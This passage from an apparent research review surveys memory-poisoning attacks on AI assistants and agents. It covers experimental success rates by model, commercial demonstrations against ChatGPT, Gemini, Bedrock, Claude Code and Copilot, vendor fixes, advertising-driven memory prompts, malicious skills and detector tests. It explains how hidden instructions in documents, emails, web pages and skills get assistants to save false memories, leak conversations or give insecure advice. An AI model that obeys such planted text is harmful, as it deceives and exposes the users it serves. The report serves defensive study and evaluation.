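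In some tests the model saved entries itself, and in the others a separate memory manager did. The manager saw the user's question and the assistant's answer but never the document, so the attack could succeed only if the false memory first appeared in the answer. An injection counted as successful if a language model judged that the saved entry had the attacker's intended meaning.

| Model | Behavioural goals, model saves | Behavioural goals, manager saves | Agent-action goals, model saves | Agent-action goals, manager saves |
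|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

These rates depend on the attack as much as on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a weaker attack from earlier work. When the model did its own saving, this attack planted fewer than 5 per cent of the behavioural memories on GPT-5.5, compared with 62 per cent on Gemini and 79 per cent on DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 did worse than Gemini under the stronger attack, so a developer who had tested only the weaker one would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 was much safer.

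The models also differed in what they told the user when the attack failed. When Sonnet saved nothing, it openly refused the planted request in 42 per cent of the behavioural cases and 61 per cent of the agent-action cases, often explaining that the document contained an injection. The other models usually answered the user's question without mentioning the planted request. A user who does not know that the document is hostile may give it to another assistant.

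Translating the documents but leaving the attack text in English made little difference. Across 200 documents in 20 languages other than English, saving rates for behavioural goals ranged from 66 per cent for Sonnet to 99.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

### The software around the model

Sonnet's low rates are partly due to the software it ran in. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models on 100 of the pairs, half of each kind, in setups that imitated OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's assistants. Each setup had its own system prompt, memory tool and format for attached documents.

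| Model | OpenAI-style setup | Anthropic-style setup | Google-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in one setup and almost none in another. Sonnet's rate more than doubled when it moved from Anthropic's setup to OpenAI's. Rates also varied by model within the same setup. On agent-action goals in the OpenAI-style setup, Sonnet saved 56 per cent of false memories, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent for Gemini.

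Copying Anthropic's setup would not necessarily make OpenAI safe. A single attack text may fit one memory tool better than another, and an attacker who knew the setup could adjust the text to it. The setups are also reconstructions. Pulipaka and colleagues based the system prompts mainly on leaked copies and learned the document formats by uploading files and asking each assistant what it could see.

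The choice of memory manager also had a large effect. Given the same conversations from all six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64 per cent. The main tests used Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five managers overall. The rates for manager-controlled memory in the first table would probably have been lower with most of the others.

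### Related and unrelated requests

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how a saved memory affects later sessions by taking 400 of the goals and starting new sessions without the document. For behavioural goals, the session was a conversation of three to six turns. For agent-action goals, the agent worked in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, with task files, a profile of the user and a memory file. The user's request was on the same subject as the false memory in only half the sessions. The table gives the range across the six models.

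| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behavioural memory used | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent-action memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent-action memory used | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A language model chose which entries to retrieve. The usage rates come from sessions in which the researchers had already placed the false memory where the agent would read it.

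An unrelated request therefore protects the user at both stages. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to what they call contextual assimilation, in which a false memory that looks like a preference or working rule for the current task can shape the result while the agent still appears to be doing what the user asked. The effect also varied with the kind of work, as agents acted on the false memory in 27 of 30 server-administration sessions but only 5 of 54 sessions managing a brand's social media.

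Memories meant to make an agent leak data were among the hardest to plant. Once these were in memory, though, all six models acted on them more often than on any other kind, from 44 per cent of sessions for Sonnet to 67 per cent for Gemini. Models seem more likely to reject content when it appears in a document with an instruction to remember it than when it is already in their memory.

That comparison needs some care because the later test included memories that the tested model had refused to write. Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save the attacker's goals, so that the wording would be realistic. If a model refused, they used an entry written by a more compliant one. Sonnet agreed to save only 56.5 per cent of the agent-action goals, so more than two fifths of the memories in its test were ones it had declined to write. Its usage rate of 60 per cent on related agent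 tasks measures how it would behave if such memories got past it, which they seldom did.

Retrieval also depends on the search method. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated this stage with a similarity search that returned the closest five entries from a store of 40 to 60. For unrelated requests, it retrieved 3 to 6 per cent of the behavioural memories but 98 to 99 per cent of the agent-action ones. They say the second figure is high because any request for agent work resembles an operational rule. The makeup of the store probably contributed, since the harmless entries were memories about the user and few of them may have matched such requests as closely as a planted rule about handling files. An agent with hundreds of genuine notes about its work might retrieve the planted rule less often.

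### From stage rates to end-to-end rates

None of these rates is the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish. On related agent tasks, Sonnet saved 6.5 per cent of the false memories, the manager retrieved 94 per cent, and the agent used 60 per cent. Multiplying the three gives

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037, or about 4 per cent.

The same multiplication gives 69 per cent for GPT-5.5, almost twenty times Sonnet's figure. The usage rates alone, 79 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 60 per cent for Sonnet, would make Sonnet look nearly as exposed.

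Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that the memories an attack plants behave like those the researchers used in the later stages. In an appendix, Pulipaka and colleagues avoid this assumption for five of the models by following the memories the attack actually planted. The next table compares those results for related requests with products calculated for this report from the main stage rates.

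| Model | Behavioural, product of main rates | Behavioural, followed through | Agent-action, product of main rates | Agent-action, followed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 41.0% | 79% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58.0% | 69% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 52.0% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 73.9% | 57% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 69.0% | 63% | 66.0% |

Most of the pairs are close. Sonnet's 3 per cent on agent tasks comes from three saved memories in 100 attempts, and the agent retrieved and acted on all three. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, so the result is compatible with the 4 per cent from multiplication, but also with 2 or 7 per cent.

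The biggest gap between the appendix and the main test is for GPT-5.4 on agent tasks. It comes mainly from the first stage, where the model saved 81 per cent of the memories in the appendix and 97 per cent in the main test. Sonnet's rates of saving and using behavioural memories were both higher in the appendix. One possible reason for the higher usage rate is selection, since the false memories Sonnet saves may also be the ones it is most likely to treat as true later.

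For unrelated requests, the results that were followed through from saving to use were at most 1 per cent for behavioural goals and 5 per cent for agent-action goals. The appendix also gives a much higher figure of 27.5 per cent, for Gemini on unrelated agent tasks with similarity search, but this is an estimate and almost certainly too high. It multiplies a saving rate of 66 per cent, a retrieval rate of 100 per cent and a usage rate of 41.7 per cent. The usage rate is based on only the 12 memories that the manager had selected as relevant, of which the agent used five. Similarity search retrieved all 66, including the 54 that the manager had not selected. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed every memory in the agent's context, Gemini acted on seven of the 66, for an end-to-end rate of 7 per cent. The rate with similarity search was probably close to that.

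### Two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and the same open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases covering six classes of attack and seven kinds of task, such as email, web browsing and running code. After each task, a judge model checked whether the memory store contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, the agent received a related request in a second session, and the judge checked whether its response reflected the instruction.

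Their paper gives separate rates for how often an attack was saved to memory and how often a saved attack later affected the agent. The end-to-end figures below were calculated from its table by multiplying the two rates for each class of attack.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later effect | OpenClaw: end to end | HERMES: saved | HERMES: later effect | HERMES: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
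| Direct command to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command triggered by a user's ordinary reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
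| Harmful step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The averages give each class equal weight. On the five classes that apply to both agents, HERMES averages 44 per cent, so its extra write channel does not explain the difference. The paper's introduction gives averages across the two agents of 50 per cent for saving and 41 per cent for later effect, which describe neither agent well.

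Part of the gap comes from how freely each agent saves. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep, and Dash and colleagues report that it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily help it reach. HERMES saved plausible false facts almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. But how each agent reloads its memory matters even more. Over the five shared classes, HERMES saved about twice as many of the attacker's instructions as OpenClaw, and those it saved were nearly four times as likely to have an effect. The difference is clearest for the command triggered by a user's reply, which the two agents saved at similar rates, 68 and 76 per cent. It affected the later session 14 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 93 per cent on HERMES.

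This fits the design of the two agents, since HERMES puts its stored memory into the system prompt when a session starts, while OpenClaw has to search for it. An agent that never searches its memory cannot act on a poisoned entry or benefit from a good one. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". Comparing two agents can show the direction of this relationship but hardly that it is proportional, particularly when the agents differ in so many other ways.

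OpenClaw's low figure also depends on its configuration. Pulipaka and colleagues describe OpenClaw as always putting all its memories in the context window, and agents in their OpenClaw-style workspace usually acted on related memories. The two papers may have used different versions of OpenClaw or different parts of its memory, so the 5 per cent figure may not apply to every installation.

### Assistants that store their mail

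Torres and colleagues' GhostWriter attack hardly has to persuade the agent to save anything, because the agent already stores what arrives in the inbox. They adapted five published memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to work as office assistants and ran each on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each assistant first processed five simulated working days of email, meetings and calendar events. They then delivered a poisoned message in one of 16 scenarios, sent the request that the attacker had planned for, and repeated each scenario five times.

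About 98 per cent of the poisoned content reached memory intact. Most combinations of memory system and model saved all of it. Only Mem0 and ExpeL lost some, because they rewrite content before storing it. The 98 per cent therefore mainly reflects software that stores everything it receives, whereas GPT-5.5's 99.8 per cent in the document tests depended on the model choosing to call a memory tool. Rewriting also made entries harder to find. Retrieval averaged about 94 per cent on GPT and DeepSeek, but on the other two models it fell as low as 57 per cent for Mem0 and 65 per cent for ExpeL.

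The activation rate, which is how often the poisoned memory changes what the assistant does, averaged about 60 per cent. Torres and colleagues introduce this as a rate "after retrieval" but also present it as the overall result of the attack. If it counts only cases where the assistant retrieved the entry, the end-to-end rate is lower, at about 55 per cent if, for example, 98 per cent of entries were saved and 94 per cent retrieved.

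These messages were least effective against ExpeL, with activation rates between 28 and 63 per cent depending on the model. ExpeL stores past tasks as examples, which Torres and colleagues suggest a model treats as less authoritative than stored facts. MemoryOS running on Llama also had a low rate, 42 per cent, but partly because it often failed to carry out the user's request at all.

The researchers ran the same scenarios with a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo. The assistants stored it about as often, but it rarely affected the later session, partly because it bore little resemblance to the user's later request and so was seldom retrieved. ExpeL was the exception and followed the injection 92 per cent of the time. It had been the best at resisting false information in its memory but was by far the worst at resisting a direct command, so a developer who tested only one kind of attack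 would misjudge its safety.

The 60 per cent rate applies to requests that the attacker had anticipated. Unlike the document tests, these tests included no unrelated requests, which would probably have lowered the rate. However, an email attacker can often guess what an office worker will ask for, since most people will eventually ask an assistant to email a client or arrange a meeting.

### Web pages and onward spread

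The evidence on web browsing is thinner. Torres and colleagues complain that Zombie Agents needs an agent to store the same content hundreds of times. They also object that its researchers tested it on their own agent rather than on established memory systems, which is a fair reason to doubt how far the result applies to other systems. The tests by Torres and colleagues only partly meet that standard themselves, because they built a common wrapper for the five systems and changed MemoryOS to save summaries of its actions.

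There is better evidence that text from a web page can enter memory once an agent has the page. Of the 700 documents that Pulipaka and colleagues used, 72 were web pages, and their weaker attack adapts one that Raghav and Choong had studied on agents that fetch pages. But the user supplied the page in these tests, so they don't show how often a browsing agent would come across a poisoned page by itself, or whether it would then still be working on a task that led it to save anything.

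A poisoned memory might also spread by making an agent pass the attacker's content to other people or their agents. In the document tests, 45 of the agent-action goals involved this kind of spread or targeted third parties, for example by attaching an outside document to closed support tickets. Agents with the poisoned memory carried out 27 per cent (Sonnet) to 47 per cent (Gemini) of these goals, counting related and unrelated requests together.

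That covers only the first step, because no second agent received the message. To continue the chain, the recipient's agent would have to save the content, retrieve it later and pass it on again. If each affected agent reaches *m* others, and a fraction *p* of them do all three, it produces *mp* new cases on average. The spread tends to die out when *mp* is below 1. If *p* were 4 per cent, *mp* would be 0.4 among people who each write to ten others with such agents, but 2 if they each wrote to fifty. Email assistants that store every message are more worrying, since both *m* and *p* could be large.

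### Judges, small memories and live products

Language models did much of the scoring, using fairly generous definitions of success. For behavioural goals, Pulipaka and colleagues had a judge rate the influence of the false memory from 1 to 4 and counted anything above 1, so a mild hint was enough. Counting only ratings of 3 and 4 would reduce Sonnet's overall usage rate from 35.5 to 22.5 per cent and DeepSeek's from 45.5 to 38 per cent. The judge's ratings agreed reasonably well with 50 human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). For agent tasks, the judge also counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the action or claimed to have done it. It made two mistakes in 80 decisions that were checked, both times reporting an attack that had not happened. These scoring choices could change a rate by several points, but not by enough to make the results for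 GPT-5.5 or HERMES safe.

The small memories are a bigger problem for predicting what would happen in real use. Half of the document tests began with an empty memory, and Torres and colleagues' assistants had a week of history. Harmless existing entries usually changed the saving rates in the document tests very little, but those entries were general facts about the user and were not meant to contradict the false one. In Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' experiments on shared memory, six genuine records were enough to make a planted one nearly harmless. A real assistant might have years of correct entries about a colleague's address, or no relevant entries if the attacker invents a new supplier.

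The later request also came soon after the agent stored the false entry. Over months of use, an agent might merge that entry with others, bury it under newer ones or correct it after the user complains. It might also repeat the entry in so many summaries that it becomes harder to remove. These tests do not show which outcome is more common.

For email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues delivered the attacker's text in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. This makes the attack easier because the attacker doesn't have to get the agent to open the right message, but it also makes it harder by giving the agent a warning that a real inbox may lack. It is therefore hard to tell whether the rates are too high or too low.

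Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks on live products, choosing 25 for each. The attacks produced the false memory in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 on Kimi and only 16 on Gemini. The Gemini result appears only in an appendix. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not form memories, and sometimes said it had saved one when none was visible.

The researchers chose these 25 attacks from those that had already worked in their simulation, so the result of 24 out of 25 (96 per cent) estimates how often a simulated success carries over to the product, not how often attacks succeed overall. For example, all six agent-action attacks selected for Sonnet worked on the live product, but only 6.5 per cent of such attacks had worked in the simulation. The researchers did not try the other 93.5 per cent on the live product, where some might have succeeded. The check still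 shows that the simulated successes on ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi were mostly real. It tested only whether the product saved the memory, not whether the assistant would use it in a later conversation.

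## Demonstrations on commercial products and attempts seen in use

Pulipaka and colleagues' live trials ended once the assistant had saved the false memory. On some commercial products, security researchers have also shown the later harm, usually by playing both attacker and victim. Such a demonstration proves that outside text could lead to harm in the version and settings tested. It gives no success rate, because researchers publish the attempt that worked and seldom count the ones that failed. It also doesn't show whether anyone else has used the attack. Finding that out requires observing real traffic or marketplaces, where the attacks seen so far have been simpler than the ones researchers demonstrate.

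### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

In September 2024, Johann Rehberger disclosed an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app that he called SpAIware. According to his post on the security blog Embrace The Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the victim only had to have ChatGPT read a hostile website or document. ChatGPT then saved an instruction in its long-term memory, which it loads into every new conversation. From then on, ChatGPT sent everything the user typed, along with its own replies, to a server that Rehberger controlled. It sent the data in the web address of an image that could be invisible.

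Rehberger had reported the image leak to OpenAI in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a long-term memory. The memory feature made the leak much worse, since one malicious page could expose every later conversation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a formal model of SpAIware and identifies the assumption the attack breaks, which is that a new session starts without anything the model kept from untrusted content. Manuel Herrador and Rehberger analysed the attack in a 2026 article in *Future Generation Computer Systems*.

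An attacker can plant a memory entry first and decide later what it will do. In *Trust No AI* (2024), Rehberger describes a version in which the poisoned memory made ChatGPT repeatedly contact a server for new instructions. A user who found that entry would know something was wrong, but could not tell from it what instructions the attacker had sent since.

In early 2025, Rehberger planted false information about the user in Gemini's memory. Google had already set up Gemini so that it generally would not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows that a document could get around this protection by delaying the write until the user's next reply, which Gemini mistook for permission. Gemini saved that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat,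 and it used the entry when Rehberger asked his age.

These facts were jokes, and no data left the account. Gemini also displayed a notice with a link to the saved information when it wrote to memory, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. The demonstration still matters because an assistant that has stored a false fact, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier, can mislead its user without contacting the attacker.

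Other demonstrations show the same pattern. In 2025 Rehberger found a persistent leak in Windsurf, a coding tool, and the company promised to work on fixes, according to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack in which a file the user shared caused ChatGPT to save instructions to its memory. ChatGPT then leaked sensitive data before answering each new query.

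### Memory loaded as instructions

A saved entry has more influence if the software places it among the agent's instructions. The attackers in two demonstrations exploited this but got their text into memory in very different ways.

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a travel chatbot it had built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. At the end of each session, Bedrock uses a model to summarise the conversation, then loads the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year. In Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a victim asks the chatbot to read a guide to national parks that contains hidden text. The chatbot gives a normal answer, but the summary records the attacker's instructions as though they were one of the session's goals. Several days later the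 victim books a trip. The chatbot makes the booking correctly but also sends the details to the attacker's server without telling the victim.

This attack used Dash and colleagues' compaction channel on a commercial platform, though no customer was using the chatbot. Unit 42 kept Amazon's default prompts but left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter, switched off. The result therefore applies to developers who turn on memory but not the filter, and Unit 42 does not estimate how many there are. Unit 42 also gave each user a separate memory, so the poisoned summary could affect only the person who had opened the page.

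The other demonstration, MemoryTrap, targeted Claude Code. According to Cisco, the agent keeps notes in memory files on the user's computer, and the version tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt. The user asked Claude Code to set up a code repository and approved the installation of a software package. Code in that package then overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine, so the attack did not need the model to save anything. The code also changed the agent's settings so that the attacker's text accompanied every request and memory would turn back on if the user disabled it.

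Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code obeyed it every time. Cisco then planted text that presented insecure practices as project requirements. When asked where to keep an API key (a secret that gives a program access to an online service), the agent recommended a source file that would be shared with the rest of the code. It advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

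As in MemoryGraft, the attacker could already run code, so the poisoned memory added persistence. The agent, which the user had reason to trust, continued to give the bad advice in unrelated projects and after a restart.

Accounts differ on how far the attack spread. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, introduces MemoryTrap as showing how one poisoned entry can spread across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's own post demonstrates the spread across sessions and projects on a single machine. It says an attacker could also spread insecure practices to teammates, but does not demonstrate this.

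### Word documents that infect other documents

In *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, July 2026), Håkon Måløy shows that a document with hidden instructions can influence Microsoft's Copilot when someone uses it as source material in Word. Copilot alters the text it is drafting and copies the hidden instructions into the new document, so the attack persists in the user's files without needing agent memory. If a colleague later uses the new document as a source, the same thing can happen again, even if the original file is gone.

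In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. Copilot then changes internal figures in the employee's financial report, and when the employee shares that report, it corrupts the next report. The recipient has little reason to be suspicious, since the report came from a colleague. Deleting every entry in Copilot's memory would not remove the infection from the reports.

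Researchers had already built a self-copying attack, Morris II, for email assistants. Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations of such an attack spreading through documents in ordinary use of a mainstream office suite. In his demonstration, the recipient's assistant takes up the attacker's text and passes it on, a step that the laboratory tests of onward spread left out. The same arithmetic applies as for poisoned memories, so such a worm could grow in one office and die out in another.

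### What the vendors fixed

| Product | Vendor's response | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI closed the image leak in the macOS app in September 2024 | Outside text could still write to memory |
| Gemini | Google rated the risk low and left open whether it would make a fix | The demonstrated write, when Rehberger published |
| Bedrock agents | Amazon pointed to protections that developers can turn on | The attack on agents without those protections |
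| Claude Code | Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 | Code running as the user could still edit memories and settings |
| Copilot in Word | Microsoft introduced a new editing mode, then a newer model | The attack still worked when Måløy published |

In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that websites could plant memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a full demonstration that stole conversations. OpenAI's September update blocked the theft, but according to Embrace The Red, it did not stop the planting of memories. Live trials by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that memories could still be planted in 2026.

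Google had done something similar. According to Techzine, it limited earlier attacks on Gemini by restricting the links Gemini could display, and took no further steps against the underlying weakness once there was no known way to get data out. Preventing data theft first is sensible, because stolen conversations are usually worse than a false fact such as a wrong birthday. But it does not prevent false facts, and the attacker may find another way to get data out. Radware's demonstration leaked data through OpenAI's own servers as well as through images.

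Amazon and Anthropic disagreed with the researchers more about who was responsible for preventing the attacks than about what had happened. Amazon told Unit 42 that such concerns are easy to mitigate with Guardrails, and Unit 42 agrees that the attack is not a vulnerability in Bedrock. However, Unit 42 reports no run with Guardrails on, so its demonstration does not test Amazon's claim. Unit 42 also recommends first using a model to check whether the user's input is safe, but the input here was an ordinary request to read a web page, so the check probably would not have flagged it.

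According to Cisco, Anthropic treats the person using the computer as fully trusted. Scripts that run as that person are therefore allowed to change the agent's memory, and users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This is a normal rule for desktop software, and no memory system could by itself make a malicious package safe to run. The rule suits coding agents less well, because in Cisco's demonstration Claude Code itself offered to install the packages. The change in version 2.1.50 gives poisoned notes less authority but doesn't prevent anyone from writing them.

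Microsoft tried hardest to remove the behaviour itself, but the attack still worked after its changes. In En Klype Salt's timeline, Måløy reported the Word attack on 6 March 2026 and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. The new editing mode went live on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy verified that it stopped his original wording, but he reproduced the attack the same day with a different task. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. On 15 July the attack worked again, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6.

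A developer who retests only the reported wording is using a fixed attack, which has the same weaknesses as the fixed attacks in the single-task experiments. Måløy published after 144 days, while the problem was still unresolved, and described the type of attack without releasing the text that triggers it. He advises customers to review outside documents before giving them to Copilot and to check its output. This is reasonable but demanding, because the instructions are hidden and an altered figure may look normal.

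### Companies that ask to be remembered

The best field evidence on memory poisoning concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were using web links to make assistants remember them favourably, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A typical link sits behind a button offering to summarise an article. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the article and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive links put whole passages of marketing copy into the request.

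Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over a 60-day period and found 50 distinct prompts aimed at AI assistants' memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

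These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked a link, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. The post's example of a successful write uses a fictional website, and its story about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned memory is hypothetical.

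The attempts could well have had some effect. In the document tests, assistants often acted on a planted preference when a later request concerned the same subject. Readers of a company's blog are also more likely than most people to ask about the company's line of business. But someone first has to click the link, and the assistant has to accept the request it carries.

Microsoft's count of 31 companies is a minimum. Microsoft could see only links in the email traffic it examined, and most buttons on web pages are never emailed to anyone. Its published queries search for words about memory, trust and citation, and every prompt it counted contained such language. They would probably miss a company that only supplied a flattering false fact. The count does not show how common the practice is among businesses, because Microsoft did not publish how many companies or links it examined.

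These links are difficult for one of the protections Microsoft lists, which is separating the user's instructions from outside content. The company behind the link wrote the text, but it arrives in the box where the user types. The assistant would have to identify requests that came from a link and treat them as less trustworthy than typed ones.

The finding also appears in the OECD's incident database, with errors. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently confusing it with the number of prompts. It also says that the manipulation "leads to indirect harm", which Microsoft did not measure. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD states that the database does not represent its official views. Someone counting incidents from such a database would be treating one company's blog post as independent evidence.

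### Malicious skills

Criminals have shown more interest in skills, which people share on public marketplaces. A skill can include programs as well as instructions, so it is a familiar way to distribute malware.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises a campaign that the security company AIR reported on 26 November. Since July, an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. Installing or using one ran a hidden program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. AIR counted 487 public repositories still carrying the files. Of these, 413 were forks, copies of existing repositories that users can make with a click, so the total reflects copying more than separate attacks. Another 20 belonged to genuine developers, and the attacker had altered them with a stolen access token. These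 altered repositories are evidence of a real victim, unlike Microsoft's count of links.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports August 2026 research by Zenity Labs, another security company, on attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure may overstate the number of victims, because some downloads may have been of a harmless version and one machine can account for many downloads.

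The delay defeats checks made when a skill is first published. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless fake skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. AIR changed the page after the skill passed review. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's account, reached 26,000 agents. One malicious skill from the November campaign was still on a marketplace, listed as having passed three security audits.

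Other skills hide their purpose from the reviewer. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills, not all of them malicious. The share of malicious skills in such a sample would not carry over to the skills people install, because VirusTotal scans files that people submit, often when they already suspect them.

A malicious skill is a form of poisoned procedural memory, but the user installs it ready-made. In the November campaign, the damage came from an ordinary malicious program, which would have worked regardless of what was in the model's memory. These cases show that attackers already use the sources from which agents get their procedures, but not that attackers have induced agents to write bad procedures themselves, as Dash and colleagues did in their experiments.

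### Undetected cases and commercial interests

Successful memory poisoning is hard to notice. A user who gets a slanted recommendation has little reason to connect it with a button clicked weeks earlier, and in Unit 42's demonstration the booking went through exactly as the victim had asked. Outside investigators cannot normally read the memories in private accounts, and searches like Microsoft's tend to find only the clumsier attempts. The shortage of confirmed victims is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks rarely succeed, but it does not suggest that they often do.

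Published demonstrations are also a skewed sample, because researchers choose products they can access and rarely publish failed attacks. One exception is Pluto Security's report that Claude Tag refused all of Pluto's injections. A product with no published successful attack may be well defended, or researchers may not have tried very hard to break it.

The companies supplying this evidence also have a commercial interest in how it is presented. Security companies benefit when customers are worried, and Unit 42's post recommends several Palo Alto Networks products as protection. Companies that make assistants have an incentive to call a weakness unlikely or easy to mitigate, or to make it the user's responsibility. Microsoft has both incentives, since it sells Copilot and also the email security product for which it published search queries. These incentives don't make the findings false.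 Microsoft confirmed the behaviour that Måløy reported, and Anthropic changed its product after hearing from Cisco, so those demonstrations have support beyond the researchers' own accounts.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reviewed AIR's June demonstration and marked which parts he could verify and which came only from the company. GitHub's public record preserved the submission, its review and the file, but outsiders have no such record for checking how many agents were reached.

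Some news stories about these attacks are not based on a real incident or product. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint described a travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text, saves a fake emergency booking service to its memory, and recommends it a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* presented this as new findings, although it also called the work a threat model. The original, Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, begins the example with "Suppose", uses an invented company, and calls the accompanying program "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario".

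That program contains no language model. It searches a made-up page for phrases Faizan put there, saves what it finds, and repeats it when asked a question moments later. The "defended" version rejects the entry because its rules look for similar wording. The program explains the idea clearly enough, but Faizan's code fixed the outcome in advance, and it adds nothing to what the ChatGPT and Bedrock demonstrations had already established about real models.

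## Tests of filters, memory-writing rules and retrieval checks

A developer can check for an attacker's text when the agent first reads it, when the agent is about to save it, or when a later session retrieves it. Each check can fail by letting malicious content through or by blocking harmless content, so a test has to measure both.

### Detectors at the input

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on attacks from their benchmark and on harmless inputs, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning. The table uses "command-like" for what they call strong-signal attacks and "fact-like" for weak-signal attacks. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flagged.

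| Detector | All attacks caught | Command-like caught | Fact-like caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
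| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to look for injections, had the best balance, but it caught fact-like content only half as often as command-like content. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks, so an input it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it didn't flag.

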